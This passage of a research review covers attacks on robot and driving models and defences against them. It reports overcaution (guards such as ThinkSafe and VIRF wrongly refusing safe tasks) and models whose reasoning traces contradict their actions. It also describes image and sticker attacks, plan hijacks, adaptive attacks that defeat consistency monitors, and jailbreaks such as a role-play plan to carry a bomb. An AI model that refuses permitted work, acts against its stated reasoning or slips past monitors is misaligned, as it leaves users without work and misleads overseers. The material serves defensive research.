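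The biggest limitation is that the researchers built the vulnerability into the robot. The original software relied on a detector that ignores written labels, and they added CLIP to represent other robots that use CLIP. They confirmed that stickers could fool EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent built on CLIP, but they report no success rate. The simulator also simplifies grasping by attaching any object to the gripper once it is close enough.

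Iranmanesh and Liu propose three defences but test none. The robot could require several views before storing a label, treat objects with visible writing as suspicious, or run the classifier again just before a grasp. Running the classifier again would probably have helped little in these experiments, because the sticker was in view during the grasp and CLIP could have made the same mistake again. Several views would help only if the sticker was unreadable from some of them.

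### Removing or adding one object in the image

An attacker can also falsify the scene without any visible writing by changing the camera image directly. Many earlier attacks of this kind disrupted the whole image, which often made the robot stop. In one driving example, the model's reasoning described a plate of fruit and a cat as unrelated to a road, and the model made no decision. In *AdvEDM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore changed what the model perceives about one object and tried to leave the rest of the scene intact.

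One version of their attack removes an object from the model's perception, and the other adds one. The attacker needs the encoder that turns images into vectors, which is often public, but not the language model that does the reasoning. The removal attack looks for a small change to the image that minimises

$$w_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}} + w_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}} + w_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}}$$

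The first term makes the encoder's summary of the whole image less similar to the object's name. The second makes the encoder represent the part of the image containing the object as if it were blank. The third keeps the representation of everything else close to the original. Each $w$ is the weight of its term. The version that adds an object uses a reference picture of the object and makes the features of a background area similar to those of the picture.

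On 1,000 ordinary photographs, removal succeeded 76.8% of the time, and the models still mentioned 66.7% of the other objects. Addition succeeded 70.2% of the time, and the models still mentioned 71.6% of the other objects. Earlier attacks changed the target object about as often or more often, but the models then mentioned less than 20% of the others. The third term seems to be responsible for much of this precision, since without it the models mentioned only about 35% of the other objects after removal and about 40% after addition.

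Wang, Zhang and colleagues then tested tasks where a model must choose an action. Each set contained 100 images, and they averaged the results over four models.

| Test | Object removed | Object added |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop robot tasks | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| Driving, Dolphins | 74.5% | 71.5% |
| Driving, DriveLM | 80.8% | 76.3% |

An attack counted as successful if the model's written decision matched the one expected with the object gone or present, so the tabletop figures measure success in the plan. The researchers also connected the models to a real UR robot arm to demonstrate the effects, but they report no separate success rate for its movements.

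A model's reasoning can be coherent even when the scene it describes is false. In a driving scene with a green light and a truck ahead, removing vehicles from the model's perception led the model to reason that the road was empty and that it could safely accelerate. Adding a nonexistent pedestrian made it plan to brake and wait. Both reasoning traces described the green light correctly, and both conclusions made sense given what the model had perceived.

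One tabletop task was to take a CD off a toy car and put a toy person on a triangle. When the attack made the triangle seem absent, the model still planned to move the CD, then paused for further instructions because it had nowhere to put the toy person. When the attack made a cup seem present, the model planned to put the toy person in the cup. Making the carrot seem absent would probably make a robot pause in the same way. Making the robot take the knife would require the model to perceive the knife as the carrot, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested only attacks that make an object seem present or absent. They leave changes to objects' positions and relations for future work.

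The attack also weakens when the attacker doesn't know the encoder. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 described ordinary photographs, removing an object succeeded 57.7% of the time on average, even with twice the limit on pixel changes. The success rate for adding an object fell by about 30 percentage points.

The main practical obstacle is that the attacker has to alter the digital image between the camera and the model, for example by intercepting network traffic. The researchers did not print their changes or place anything in front of a camera. They suggest printed patches as a next step, but a patch would have to be just as precise while covering only part of the view.

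## Checking the reasoning against the instruction and the action

Builders often present readable reasoning as a safety feature. If a robot told to pick up a carrot writes that it will pick up a knife, a person or a program can read the plan and stop the arm in time. This argument has four premises:

- The trace drives the action.
- An observer can recognise a bad trace.
- A bad action always shows in the trace.
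- Correcting the trace changes the movement in the intended way.

The experiments that edited traces showed that how strongly the trace affects the action depends on the model. Even when the effect is strong, the other three premises can fail. A check can miss a bad plan, a correction can change the movement unpredictably, and the movement can go wrong even though the trace is sound.

### Recognising a bad plan

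Huang and colleagues built detectors for their own attack. Each detector compares the robot's plan with the user's instruction. The detectors are separate from the VLA, and their design depends on the form of the trace.

GraspVLA's trace contains a box, so a separate vision model draws its own box around the carrot in the camera image, and the detector compares the two. For MolmoAct, the detector checks whether the line on the image fits the box the vision model drew around the target. InstructVLA writes subtasks in words, so a small text encoder turns the instruction and the subtask into vectors and measures how similar their meanings are. The researchers also used GPT-5 for the same job, but it is slower and more expensive.

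| Form of the trace | Attacks rejected | Normal traces passed | Time per check | Attacks rejected by GPT-5 | Normal traces passed by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 92.5% | 87.0% | 202 ms | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Path | 87.4% | 77.0% | 114 ms | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Subtask in words | 91.9% | 86.1% | 3 ms | 100.0% | 95.5% |

GPT-5 was clearly better only at comparing words, where it caught every attack. Huang and colleagues describe the delay from their own detectors as small, which is true for InstructVLA because it takes about 1.3 seconds to generate its output. But GraspVLA runs at about five cycles a second, so a 202-millisecond check takes about as long as a cycle. The robot would have to slow down or start moving before the result arrived.

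False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is under attack and that the box detector makes one decision per run. It catches 92.5% of the attacks and wrongly rejects 13% of the normal runs, so the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.925 \times 0.001}{0.925 \times 0.001 + 0.13 \times 0.999} \approx \frac{1}{141}$$

About 140 of every 141 alarms from the box detector would interrupt a robot that was working correctly. By the same calculation, one alarm in 152 would be real for the subtask detector and one in 264 for the path detector. For half of the box detector's alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 13% to about 0.09%. But if one run in ten were under attack, 44% of its alarms would be real at the current false alarm rate.

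If the 13% applies to each trace instead of each run, false alarms would be even more frequent. GraspVLA generates about 50 traces in ten seconds, so six or seven of them would set off a false alarm. This might be tolerable if the robot only had to generate the trace again, but not if it had to stop and wait for a person.

Comparing the plan with the instruction also can't catch a grounding attack, because the plan still names the carrot. The box and path detectors offer some protection because they look for the carrot themselves. But they use the same camera image, which contains the attacker's pattern, and Huang and colleagues did not test patterns designed to fool both the detector and the robot.

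### When the attacker knows about the check

Trinh and colleagues did test a check against an adaptive attacker in their July 2026 study of three models. Their consistency score applies to DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning:

$$s = 0.5\,S_{\text{object}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{direction}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{gripper}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{form}}$$

The first term measures whether the trace names the same object as the instruction. The second and third cover the direction of movement and whether the gripper should open or close, and the fourth checks that the text is a well-formed sentence. A low score may indicate an attack.

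They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen attacked trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.996 when an attack swapped the object names, 0.999 for completely garbled traces, and 0.788 for half-garbled ones. The score could not detect shuffled sentences (0.498), but that hardly matters, because shuffling barely affected DeepThinkVLA's success.

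Against an adaptive attacker, the AUC for detecting swapped objects fell from 0.996 to 0.493, or chance level. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a limit of checks that match object names, not proof that every consistency check must fail. GPT-5 might be harder to fool than a four-term formula, but neither study tested it against an adaptive attacker. The detectors' rejection rates of 87% to 92% in the previous table therefore apply only to attackers who don't expect a check.

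### Why image attacks shift the trace and the action together

The consistency score was also poor at detecting disturbed camera images, even when the disturbances were not designed to evade it. Its AUC was 0.551 to 0.692 for one-step white-box attacks and 0.463 for strong random noise.

Trinh and colleagues explain that the model turns the disturbed image into one internal representation and derives both the trace and the movement from it, so the two shift together and still agree. If a printed pattern makes GraspVLA put its box around the knife, the arm goes to the knife, and a program comparing the box with the movement finds no mismatch. Under one-step attacks on DeepThinkVLA, larger changes in the trace tended to accompany larger changes in the movement, with a correlation of 0.44.

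This is a good reason to doubt any check that compares only the trace and the action. But it doesn't fully explain the low AUC, because the formula compares the trace with the instruction, and a trace that named the knife would still conflict with "pick up the carrot". The image attacks in this test were untargeted, and the disturbed traces stayed close in meaning to the normal ones, with a similarity of 0.90 to 0.92 (1 means identical). Most of them probably still named the right object, so there was little mismatch for the score to detect. That would also explain why Huang and colleagues' detectors did much better, since their pattern was designed to produce a plan for a different object.

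Trinh and colleagues also argue that an image attack can shift the average score by no more than 0.133, because normal traces average 0.867. The scale of the score alone sets that limit only for increases, but the average could fall by much more. Their measurements are more convincing, because none of the image disturbances they measured shifted the average by more than 0.022.

Comparing a trace with a movement is difficult even without an attacker. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which presents a monitor for driving models, notes that the reasoning often describes an action relative to the scene, while the planned path is a list of coordinates. Checking whether a path yields to a van requires knowing where the van is and what yielding would look like from the car's position.

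### A combined guard and an unfair comparison

If the trace and the action can both be wrong in the same way, a monitor might do better by also looking for unusual movements. Trinh and colleagues combined the two signals:

$$g_t = \alpha (1 - s_t) + (1 - \alpha) u_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the consistency score at step $t$, and $u_t$ ranks, from 0 to 1, how unusual the movement is compared with normal runs of the same task. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much the text counts. The robot abandons the task when $g_t$ exceeds a threshold. The researchers applied this rule to recordings of DeepThinkVLA under the ten-step white-box attack. The model had succeeded in 49.8% of those 600 episodes.

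With equal weights, the guard's success rate was 24.6 percentage points higher than that of the text check alone, but this is weak evidence that the guard is effective. In that comparison, the text check used a threshold that stopped 40% to 67% of normal runs, five to eight times the intended rate of 8%. It interrupted so many successful runs that a less sensitive monitor could easily beat it.

In an earlier test, the same threshold detected every attack with no false alarms. That test used the average score over an episode, whereas the guard reacts to any single suspicious step. Each run therefore has many chances for a false alarm, which probably explains much of the difference.

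For a fair comparison, the researchers set every threshold with the same target of stopping 8% of normal runs.

| Signals used | Normal runs stopped | Attacked runs stopped | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | – | 49.8% |
| Text only | 3.7% | 4.2% | 48.8% |
| Mostly text ($\alpha = 0.75$) | 9.0% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| Equal weights | 8.5% | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| Mostly movement ($\alpha = 0.25$) | 9.5% | 40.8% | 36.7% |
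| Movement only | 3.5% | 19.8% | 42.2% |

The apparent gain of 24.6 points became a loss of 6.6 points compared with the text check alone. No version of the guard did better than no guard. The combined guard also performed worse against an attacker who accounted for its movement check.

However, the result on task success is less informative than it seems, because a run counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and the guard never stops it. A guard can therefore only lower the rate, and even a perfect detector could not have raised it above 49.8%.

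With equal weights, the guard stopped 27.7% of the attacked runs, made up of 20% that would have failed and 7.7% that would have succeeded. It therefore caught about 40% of all failing runs and interrupted about 15% of successful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the robots would have done in the failing runs. For RD-VLA, the model with hidden reasoning, the movement check flagged every run under the same attack. The robot never succeeded in those runs, so stopping it couldn't improve the success rate, but could prevent an accident if the arm was holding a knife.

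### Bad actions behind a sound trace

Checking the reasoning trace is enough only if every bad action leaves a sign in it. Feng and colleagues found that a planned movement can become unsafe while the stated rationale stays the same. A monitor that reads only the rationale therefore cannot certify that the movement is safe, even if it interprets the rationale correctly.

The trace and the movement can also disagree without an attacker. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add a cyclist to a road scene. One driving model's trace described a need to slow down, but the model planned a path on which the car sped up. Alpamayo-1.5's trace described yielding, but the model steered without slowing. Both traces identified the danger, so someone reading only the traces would have been reassured.

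Karnik and colleagues measured a similar mismatch in DeepThinkVLA. About 81% of its traces contain a stated intention to grasp or release something. For each of these, they compared the width of the gripper's opening before the trace with its width during the next ten movements. The gripper moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the other 76.1% of cases, it moved by no more than 2 millimetres.

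Many of the cases where the gripper didn't move may be harmless, since a robot can state that it will grasp the carrot while its arm is still moving toward it. Contradictions are less likely to be harmless. When the robot stated in the trace that it would release an object, the gripper closed 23.7% of the time and opened only 8.7% of the time.

### Choosing a movement that matches the plan

One response is to leave the plan unchanged and make the movement follow it. Wu and colleagues take this approach in *Do What You Say* because their model's plans are usually better than its movements. When they trained it on the smallest of their three datasets, its written plans for familiar tasks were correct 100% of the time, and most failures happened because the arm did something else. In one example, the robot planned to pick up the soup but grasped the cream cheese.

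In a method called SEAL, the model writes a plan and then generates ten different sequences of movements, each lasting until the model would next update its plan. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end. GPT-4o then receives the plan, the first image of the episode and the predicted final image, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

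SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on ten long LIBERO tasks, depending on the training data. On new combinations of familiar skills, such as putting two objects that had never appeared together in training into a basket, it beat the other methods by up to 15 percentage points. With a different background and camera position, its success rate was 45%, more than 17 points above the next best method.

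Those results depend on unusually good predictions, because the researchers tested SEAL in simulation and used copies of the same simulator to predict the outcomes. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either could lead it to choose the wrong movement. Wu and colleagues suggest both options but don't test them. They also warn that GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, or scenes where something blocks the view. The method also can't help if all ten candidates are bad. The whole process took 347 milliseconds with ten candidates, mostly because of the calls to GPT-4o.

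### Correcting the plan while the model writes it

Karnik and colleagues instead try to improve the plan itself. They distinguish correctability, meaning whether a program can detect and improve unreliable reasoning while the model generates it, from actionability, meaning whether the improvement changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction. Their method, TRUST, uses a second model to estimate

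$$V(o, r_{<t}) = \Pr(\text{finished trace is correct} \mid o, r_{<t})$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes and $r_{<t}$ is the trace so far. If this probability falls below a threshold, TRUST considers the ten likeliest next tokens and changes their probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{TRUST}}(w) \propto \pi_\theta(w)\, e^{\beta (g(w) - \bar{g})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(w)$ is the original probability of token $w$, $g(w)$ is the second model's estimate, in log-odds, that the trace will turn out correct if $w$ comes next, and $\bar{g}$ is the average of $g$ over the ten tokens. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The correction raises the probability of tokens that are more likely to lead to a correct trace, without changing the robot's own model.

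To train the second model, the researchers generated six traces for each scene and kept the scenes where the traces contradicted one another. Claude Opus 5 then labelled each trace, marking it correct only if the images supported its claims and the proposed action suited the scene.

#### Better driving in difficult scenes

On Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST detected 86.4% of incorrect traces and wrongly flagged 10.3% of correct ones. It fixed 76.1% of the incorrect traces and made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect, which raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. Generating four complete traces and choosing the best took about as long as TRUST but raised the share to only 85.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stricter judge, rated 67.8% of traces correct before TRUST and 79.5% after it in a sample of 100 scenes.

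Correcting the reasoning also affected the driving. In the earlier example of the yellow left-turn arrow, giving the model the correct reasoning made the car slow down and reduced its path error from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. The researchers then simulated 888 driving clips and looked separately at 300 difficult ones, where the car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path without corrections.

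| Outcome | All clips, uncorrected | All clips, TRUST | Difficult clips, uncorrected | Difficult clips, TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 16.22% | 15.32% | 15.33% | 10.67% |
| Close encounter without a collision | 6.19% | 5.86% | 5.00% | 6.00% |
| Off the road | 15.99% | 15.99% | 27.00% | 24.67% |

The 30.4% reduction in collisions on the difficult clips was a fall from 46 to 32. Across all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which was not statistically significant. Collisions on the other 588 clips must therefore have risen from 98 to 104. That increase may be chance, but it means the 30.4% figure doesn't describe driving in general. Some of the improvement on the difficult clips could also come from how the researchers selected them. The uncorrected car had done badly on all of them, so almost any change might have helped a little. The selection can't easily explain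 the whole result, because choosing the best of four traces left the collision rate on those clips unchanged at 15.33%.

There is also more direct evidence that the car responded to the corrected text. On the difficult clips, TRUST more than doubled the number of statements about braking, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after such statements nearly tripled.

TRUST is still too slow for a real car. It adds about 81% to the time Alpamayo 1.5 takes to generate its output, for a total of roughly 2.3 seconds per step on a powerful processor. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 32 metres in that time.

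#### Little change in manipulation

TRUST also improved DeepThinkVLA's reasoning. The model's claims about whether the robot was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and its choices of action went from 68.8% to 85.9% correct. Its claims about which object was which, the kind that matters most in the carrot example, were already 94.4% correct and did not improve.

The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures over 1,509 episodes, so task success on LIBERO-Plus barely changed, from 78.86% to 78.26%.

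Karnik and colleagues then replaced the traces in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own traces, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. These differences could be due to chance, and the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten points, but there was no sign that correct traces helped more than gibberish. Changing the trace did alter 19% to 27% of the gripper commands, but not in a direction that matched the new text, so editing the trace did not give people a reliable way to control the robot.

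### Training for grounded and coherent reasoning

Correcting a trace has little value if the model doesn't act on it, so another approach is to train the model to connect its reasoning with what it sees and does. Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio for this purpose. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a reason for its next move and a short decision such as "yield", then plans a path. Pinocchio checks five links between these stages, and a trace counts as consistent only if every link holds:

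$$\mathcal{F} = R(o, z_1)\, R(z_1, z_2)\, R(z_2, z_3)\, R(z_3, a)\, R(z_2, a)$$

Here, $o$ is the scene, $z_1$ the description, $z_2$ the reason, $z_3$ the decision and $a$ the path. Each $R$ is 1 if the two parts it compares are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The last term compares the reason directly with the path, because a path could match a vague decision but contradict the reason for it.

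Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the examples for training the critic, and agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. During reinforcement learning, the driving model then received a reward for accurate paths and for links that Pinocchio judged consistent:

$$\text{reward} = -\text{path error} + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c(u,v)$$

where $c(u,v)$ is the critic's estimated probability that $u$ and $v$ are consistent, and $\lambda_{u,v}$ is the weight of that link. There was also a small technical reward for keeping to the required format. The researchers trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 German scenes.

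| Link | Critic's accuracy | Consistent after training on paths alone | Consistent after training with Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 81% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description and reason | 78% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Reason and decision | 94% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Decision and path | 88% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Reason and path | 90% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five links | 87% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

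The path error was about 4% larger than after training on paths alone. A simpler reward, in which a language model compared the reasoning with an expert's, reached 57.5% consistency across all five links. It did better than Pinocchio on the first two links, but Pinocchio did better on the links between the reasoning and the path. The comparison may favour Pinocchio somewhat, because Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also judged the final results.

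Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a trace to reflect how the model chose its action. A model could compute its path separately and write a consistent explanation for it. The reward is also the same whether the model changes its movement to fit its reasoning or its reasoning to fit its movement, although only the first would let people control the car by correcting its text.

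Another test used 66 scenes with artificial hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and planned a suitable path in response in only five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore a difference of two scenes.

### What an attacker could do to the corrections

None of these three studies tested its method against an attacker, so how well the methods would resist an attack has to be inferred from how they work. Foutter and colleagues call their hazard scenes adversarial, but the scenes contain dangers for the car to notice, not attempts to manipulate its reasoning.

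SEAL could make a hijack more reliable. Wu and colleagues take the plan as given, so if an attacker changes it to "pick up the knife", the method looks for a sequence of movements that ends with the knife in the gripper. InstructVLA's movements are only loosely tied to its subtask, which accidentally gives the user some protection that SEAL would remove. A robot using SEAL would first need to check the plan against the instruction. SEAL might help against attacks where the plan still names the carrot but the movement is wrong, because the simulated outcome would not match the plan.

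TRUST depends on a second model that receives the same camera images as the robot. Karnik and colleagues chose this model from the same family as the robot's own, and patterns made for one model sometimes work on a closely related one. TRUST can also choose only among the ten most likely next tokens, so a strong pattern might make "carrot" too improbable to be among them.

Pinocchio's training could help someone reading the trace notice when the path doesn't follow from the reasoning. But exposing a grounding attack would require comparing the description with the scene, and the critic makes that comparison using the same camera image that the attacker may have altered.

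## Checking the plan against the physical scene

A consistency check can't expose a plan that names the carrot but sends the gripper to the knife. That takes a grounding check, which compares the plan's claims with evidence about the scene. Before the robot picks up the carrot, the check has to establish that:

- there is a carrot on the table
- the object the gripper will close on is that carrot
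- the robot can pick it up, because it is within reach, nothing covers it and the gripper is empty
- picking it up won't cause harm

A checker can't settle any of these points from the text of the plan alone. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to find steps that are missing, repeated or out of order. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea includes pouring it twice but never adding tea leaves. The same method would probably approve a well-ordered plan to pick up a carrot that isn't in the scene.

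SayCan, a 2022 system, was an early attempt to tie a language model's choices to what the robot could do. It scored each candidate action by its affordance, a learned estimate of whether the robot could carry it out in its current situation. Such a score can rule out picking up a carrot on the far side of the room, but if a knife and a carrot are equally easy to reach, it can't rule out the knife.

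### Comparing the plan with a graph of the scene

Later systems replaced the single score with an explicit record of the scene. VeriGraph (2024) checks plans against a scene graph before the robot moves. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the plan's effects on the graph and corrects some of its errors.

Their graph contains the rooms, the objects and the robot, linked by relations such as "inside" and "holding". It also records states such as "open" or "washed". Each action changes the graph according to

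$$f(G, a) = \begin{cases} \text{eff}_a(G) & \text{if } \text{pre}_a(G) \text{ holds} \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $G$ is the graph, $a$ the action, $\text{pre}_a$ its preconditions and $\text{eff}_a$ its effects. The sign $\bot$ means that the action is invalid. To grasp a carrot, the robot must be near it and have an empty gripper, the carrot must be something a robot can grasp, and any container around it must be open. The program applies the actions in order and stops at the first invalid one. It also compares the final graph with a goal that a small language model has extracted from the instruction, such as the carrot being on a plate.

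Many errors have an obvious correction. For example, if the plan is to grasp a carrot inside a closed fridge, the program inserts steps to go to the fridge and open it. The program returns an error to the language model only when the correction isn't obvious from the graph.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues first tested this on 100 simulated household tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The success rate was 41.2% with no check, 76.4% when the program only reported errors to the model, and 76.2% when it only corrected errors itself. Doing both raised the success rate to 91.8% and increased planning time from 13.3 to 15.5 seconds. They then compared four planners on 100 longer instructions, each combining two to five tasks.

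| Planner | Success, planner alone | Success with GAVEL | Planning time alone | Planning time with GAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 75.2% | 23.0 s | 35.0 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 89.2% | 31.8 s | 39.3 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% | 16.5 s | 16.5 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% | 18.0 s | 18.2 s |

Stronger models evidently still make many errors that a simple program can find. But these tests had no attacker, and the simulation did not check whether the arm could reach an object without hitting something. The safety rules covered only closing containers and switching off appliances. In the full set of 500 longer instructions, 21 of the 38 failures that remained with Qwen3-8B came from extracting the wrong objects from the instruction. The hardest remaining problem was therefore closer to identifying which object the user meant than to judging whether the robot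 could do the task.

*SAGE* (2026) describes a similar check on preconditions, which blocked 206 invalid actions by four language models on 38 tasks. On another set of 305 tasks, it made plans more valid but no more likely to achieve the right goal. Such a check can also miss an attack, because a plan to pick up the knife can satisfy every precondition.

### Proving the plan against safety rules

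An action can be possible and still be dangerous in a particular scene. *SafeMind* (2025) gives the example of turning on a microwave with a cat inside. It divides safety rules into conditions that must always hold, actions that must happen in a certain order, and actions that must happen within a time limit. A program can prove whether a plan breaks these rules if they are written in a formal language.

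*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VIRF, a system that combines a language-model planner with a logic program. A language model drafts the program's rules from safety documents and cites the sentences it used, then a human expert accepts, corrects or rejects each draft. The researchers produced 92 rules this way in two days.

The logic program classifies each plan as safe, unsafe or unknown. If a plan is unsafe, the program gives the planner its chain of reasoning, for example that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, so there could be sparks. The planner then revises the plan. If a necessary fact is missing, the system asks the user instead of assuming it is false.

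On SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, VIRF reduced the rate of hazardous actions from 11.9% to 0% and raised the share of goals achieved from 56.8% to 77.3%. It also wrongly refused more safe tasks than the planner alone (20.2% compared with 16.5%) and took longer (25.5 seconds compared with 15.2). Explaining why a plan was unsafe reduced wrongful refusals, as a version that rejected unsafe plans without giving a reason refused 33.0% of safe tasks.

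Wu, Zheng and colleagues gave VIRF a scene description that people had checked by hand, so the 0% applies only when the description is correct. VIRF's own perception software was 76.3% accurate on 30 scenes and took an average of 168 seconds per scene. A robot relying on that software would check its plans more slowly and less reliably.

#### RoboGuard and attacks through the user's prompt

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested a rule-based system, RoboGuard, against deliberate attacks. The designer supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone. A language model applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes specific constraints in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually or never. The combined constraint is

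$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

where each $\phi^{(i)}$ comes from one rule and $\wedge$ means "and". A separate program checks the plan against $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ and replaces any plan that violates it. The model that writes the constraints never receives the user's prompt, so a jailbreak can't address it directly.

The researchers tried to make a wheeled robot perform seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, with 210 simulated trials per attack. RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak, succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who adapted the prompts to RoboGuard succeeded 2.5% of the time with access only to its inputs and outputs, and 5.2% with access to its internal constraints and the map too. The robot still completed every safe task with RoboGuard running. On a physical robot,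 RoboGuard stopped RoboPAIR on all 35 harmful requests, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, but not that $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ contains the right constraints. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable constraints. Some trials, for example, depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, removing the step-by-step reasoning that produces the constraints raised the attack's success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. Each check uses one language model call and about 4,300 tokens, but the researchers don't report the delay in seconds.

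#### SafeGate and missing information

RoboGuard did much worse in a test by another group. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the group's own system, SafeGate, on 230 commands. RoboGuard accepted 74.7% of the safe commands and 39.0% of the unsafe ones, while SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. With 100 unsafe commands, a result of zero is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%.

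SafeGate starts with a language model that looks for hazards in the command, the scene and the available information about the user. It matches each hazard to a human-written template, and fixed rules then decide whether to accept the command, reject it or ask a question. In a further test with 30 hazardous simulated scenarios, SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard allowed 28. Many of those dangers depended on missing information, such as what a bottle contains, which RoboGuard has no way to ask about.

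The comparison somewhat favours SafeGate because its designers also built the test and wrote the first templates. The test included no attacker, and the researchers give no timings. The published rates cover only the decision to accept a command. For accepted commands, SafeGate compiles a "contract" of safety conditions, uses a solver called Z3 to check the plan against them, and monitors the robot as it moves. Obi and colleagues describe these later stages as useful on a real robot but give no success rates. They matter more for the carrot example, since "pick up the carrot" is a harmless command and any danger would arise afterwards.

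### Rehearsing the plan in a copy of the scene

Another way to find a dangerous result is to try the plan in simulation. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) builds the simulation automatically from the robot's map. It finds or generates a three-dimensional model of each object, places it at the object's position on the map, and uses a language model to predict what the robot can do with it. The simulated robot then carries out the plan, and the software uses fixed rules to identify impossible steps, such as opening a fridge while the robot's only hand is full.

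A separate language model acts as a judge. It receives the user's request and a list of what changed in the scene, then labels the plan correct, incorrect or unsafe and gives a reason. In one test where the robot cut vegetables near a person, the judge rejected a plan because it left the knife within about 0.75 metres of the person.

The planner could revise its plan up to five times. Over five tasks with five runs each, the success rate rose from 24% to 88% for GPT-5, from 8% to 48% for GPT-5 Mini and from 0% to 12% for GPT-5 Nano. The judge also made some mistakes. It twice rejected a tower of blocks because it wrongly assumed that the tower had to stand inside a box.

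The main drawback is the time needed to build the simulation. For a scene with about 30 objects, it took about five minutes with ready-made models and about an hour with generated ones. This could be acceptable in a room where little moves, but a person could move the knife long before the hour was over.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested a jailbreak, a request to re-enact a film scene in which a robot carries a bomb to a laptop and activates it. The laptop stood next to a person. The judge flagged the harmful plans, although it sometimes labeled them incorrect instead of unsafe. This result is encouraging but covers only one scenario.

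### Running safety rules during the action

The checks described so far mostly happen before the robot moves. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that checks each action just before the robot takes it. The guard uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the visible objects and their properties, such as whether they are sharp. It retrieves similar past cases from its memory, then writes a short rule in code. If the rule detects a hazard, the guard blocks the action. A second set of rules covers sequences of actions, such as turning off a stove within a certain number of steps after turning it on. When the plan breaks one of these rules, the guard inserts the missing step.

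In a simulated household, the researchers compared the guard with four other guards on three agents built on GPT-4o. Of those four, the table includes ThinkSafe, which asks a model to judge each action, and AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules written by people.

| Guard | Hazardous tasks completed | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
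| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many hazardous tasks as RoboSafe but made the robot almost useless for safe ones. RoboSafe was much weaker on dangers that develop over several steps. Only 36.7% of plans were safe in those cases, up from 10.0% without a guard.

The researchers also tested role-playing jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. These led to hazardous actions 86.9% of the time without a guard and 5.2% of the time with RoboSafe. On a physical arm, RoboSafe stopped the robot from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block onto a figure, but these were single demonstrations.

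RoboSafe reportedly adds very little delay, raising the time per action from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds. This figure covers running the check and carrying out the action. It probably leaves out the time Gemini needs to examine the scene and write the rule, which would normally be much longer than 0.02 seconds. That extra delay matters for a fast model such as GraspVLA. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest running fast geometric checks on every movement and slower language-model checks less often, with extra checks when something looks abnormal.

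### One rule applied to the carrot and the knife

One of RoboSafe's example rules tests whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. Applied before the grasp, a similar rule would be

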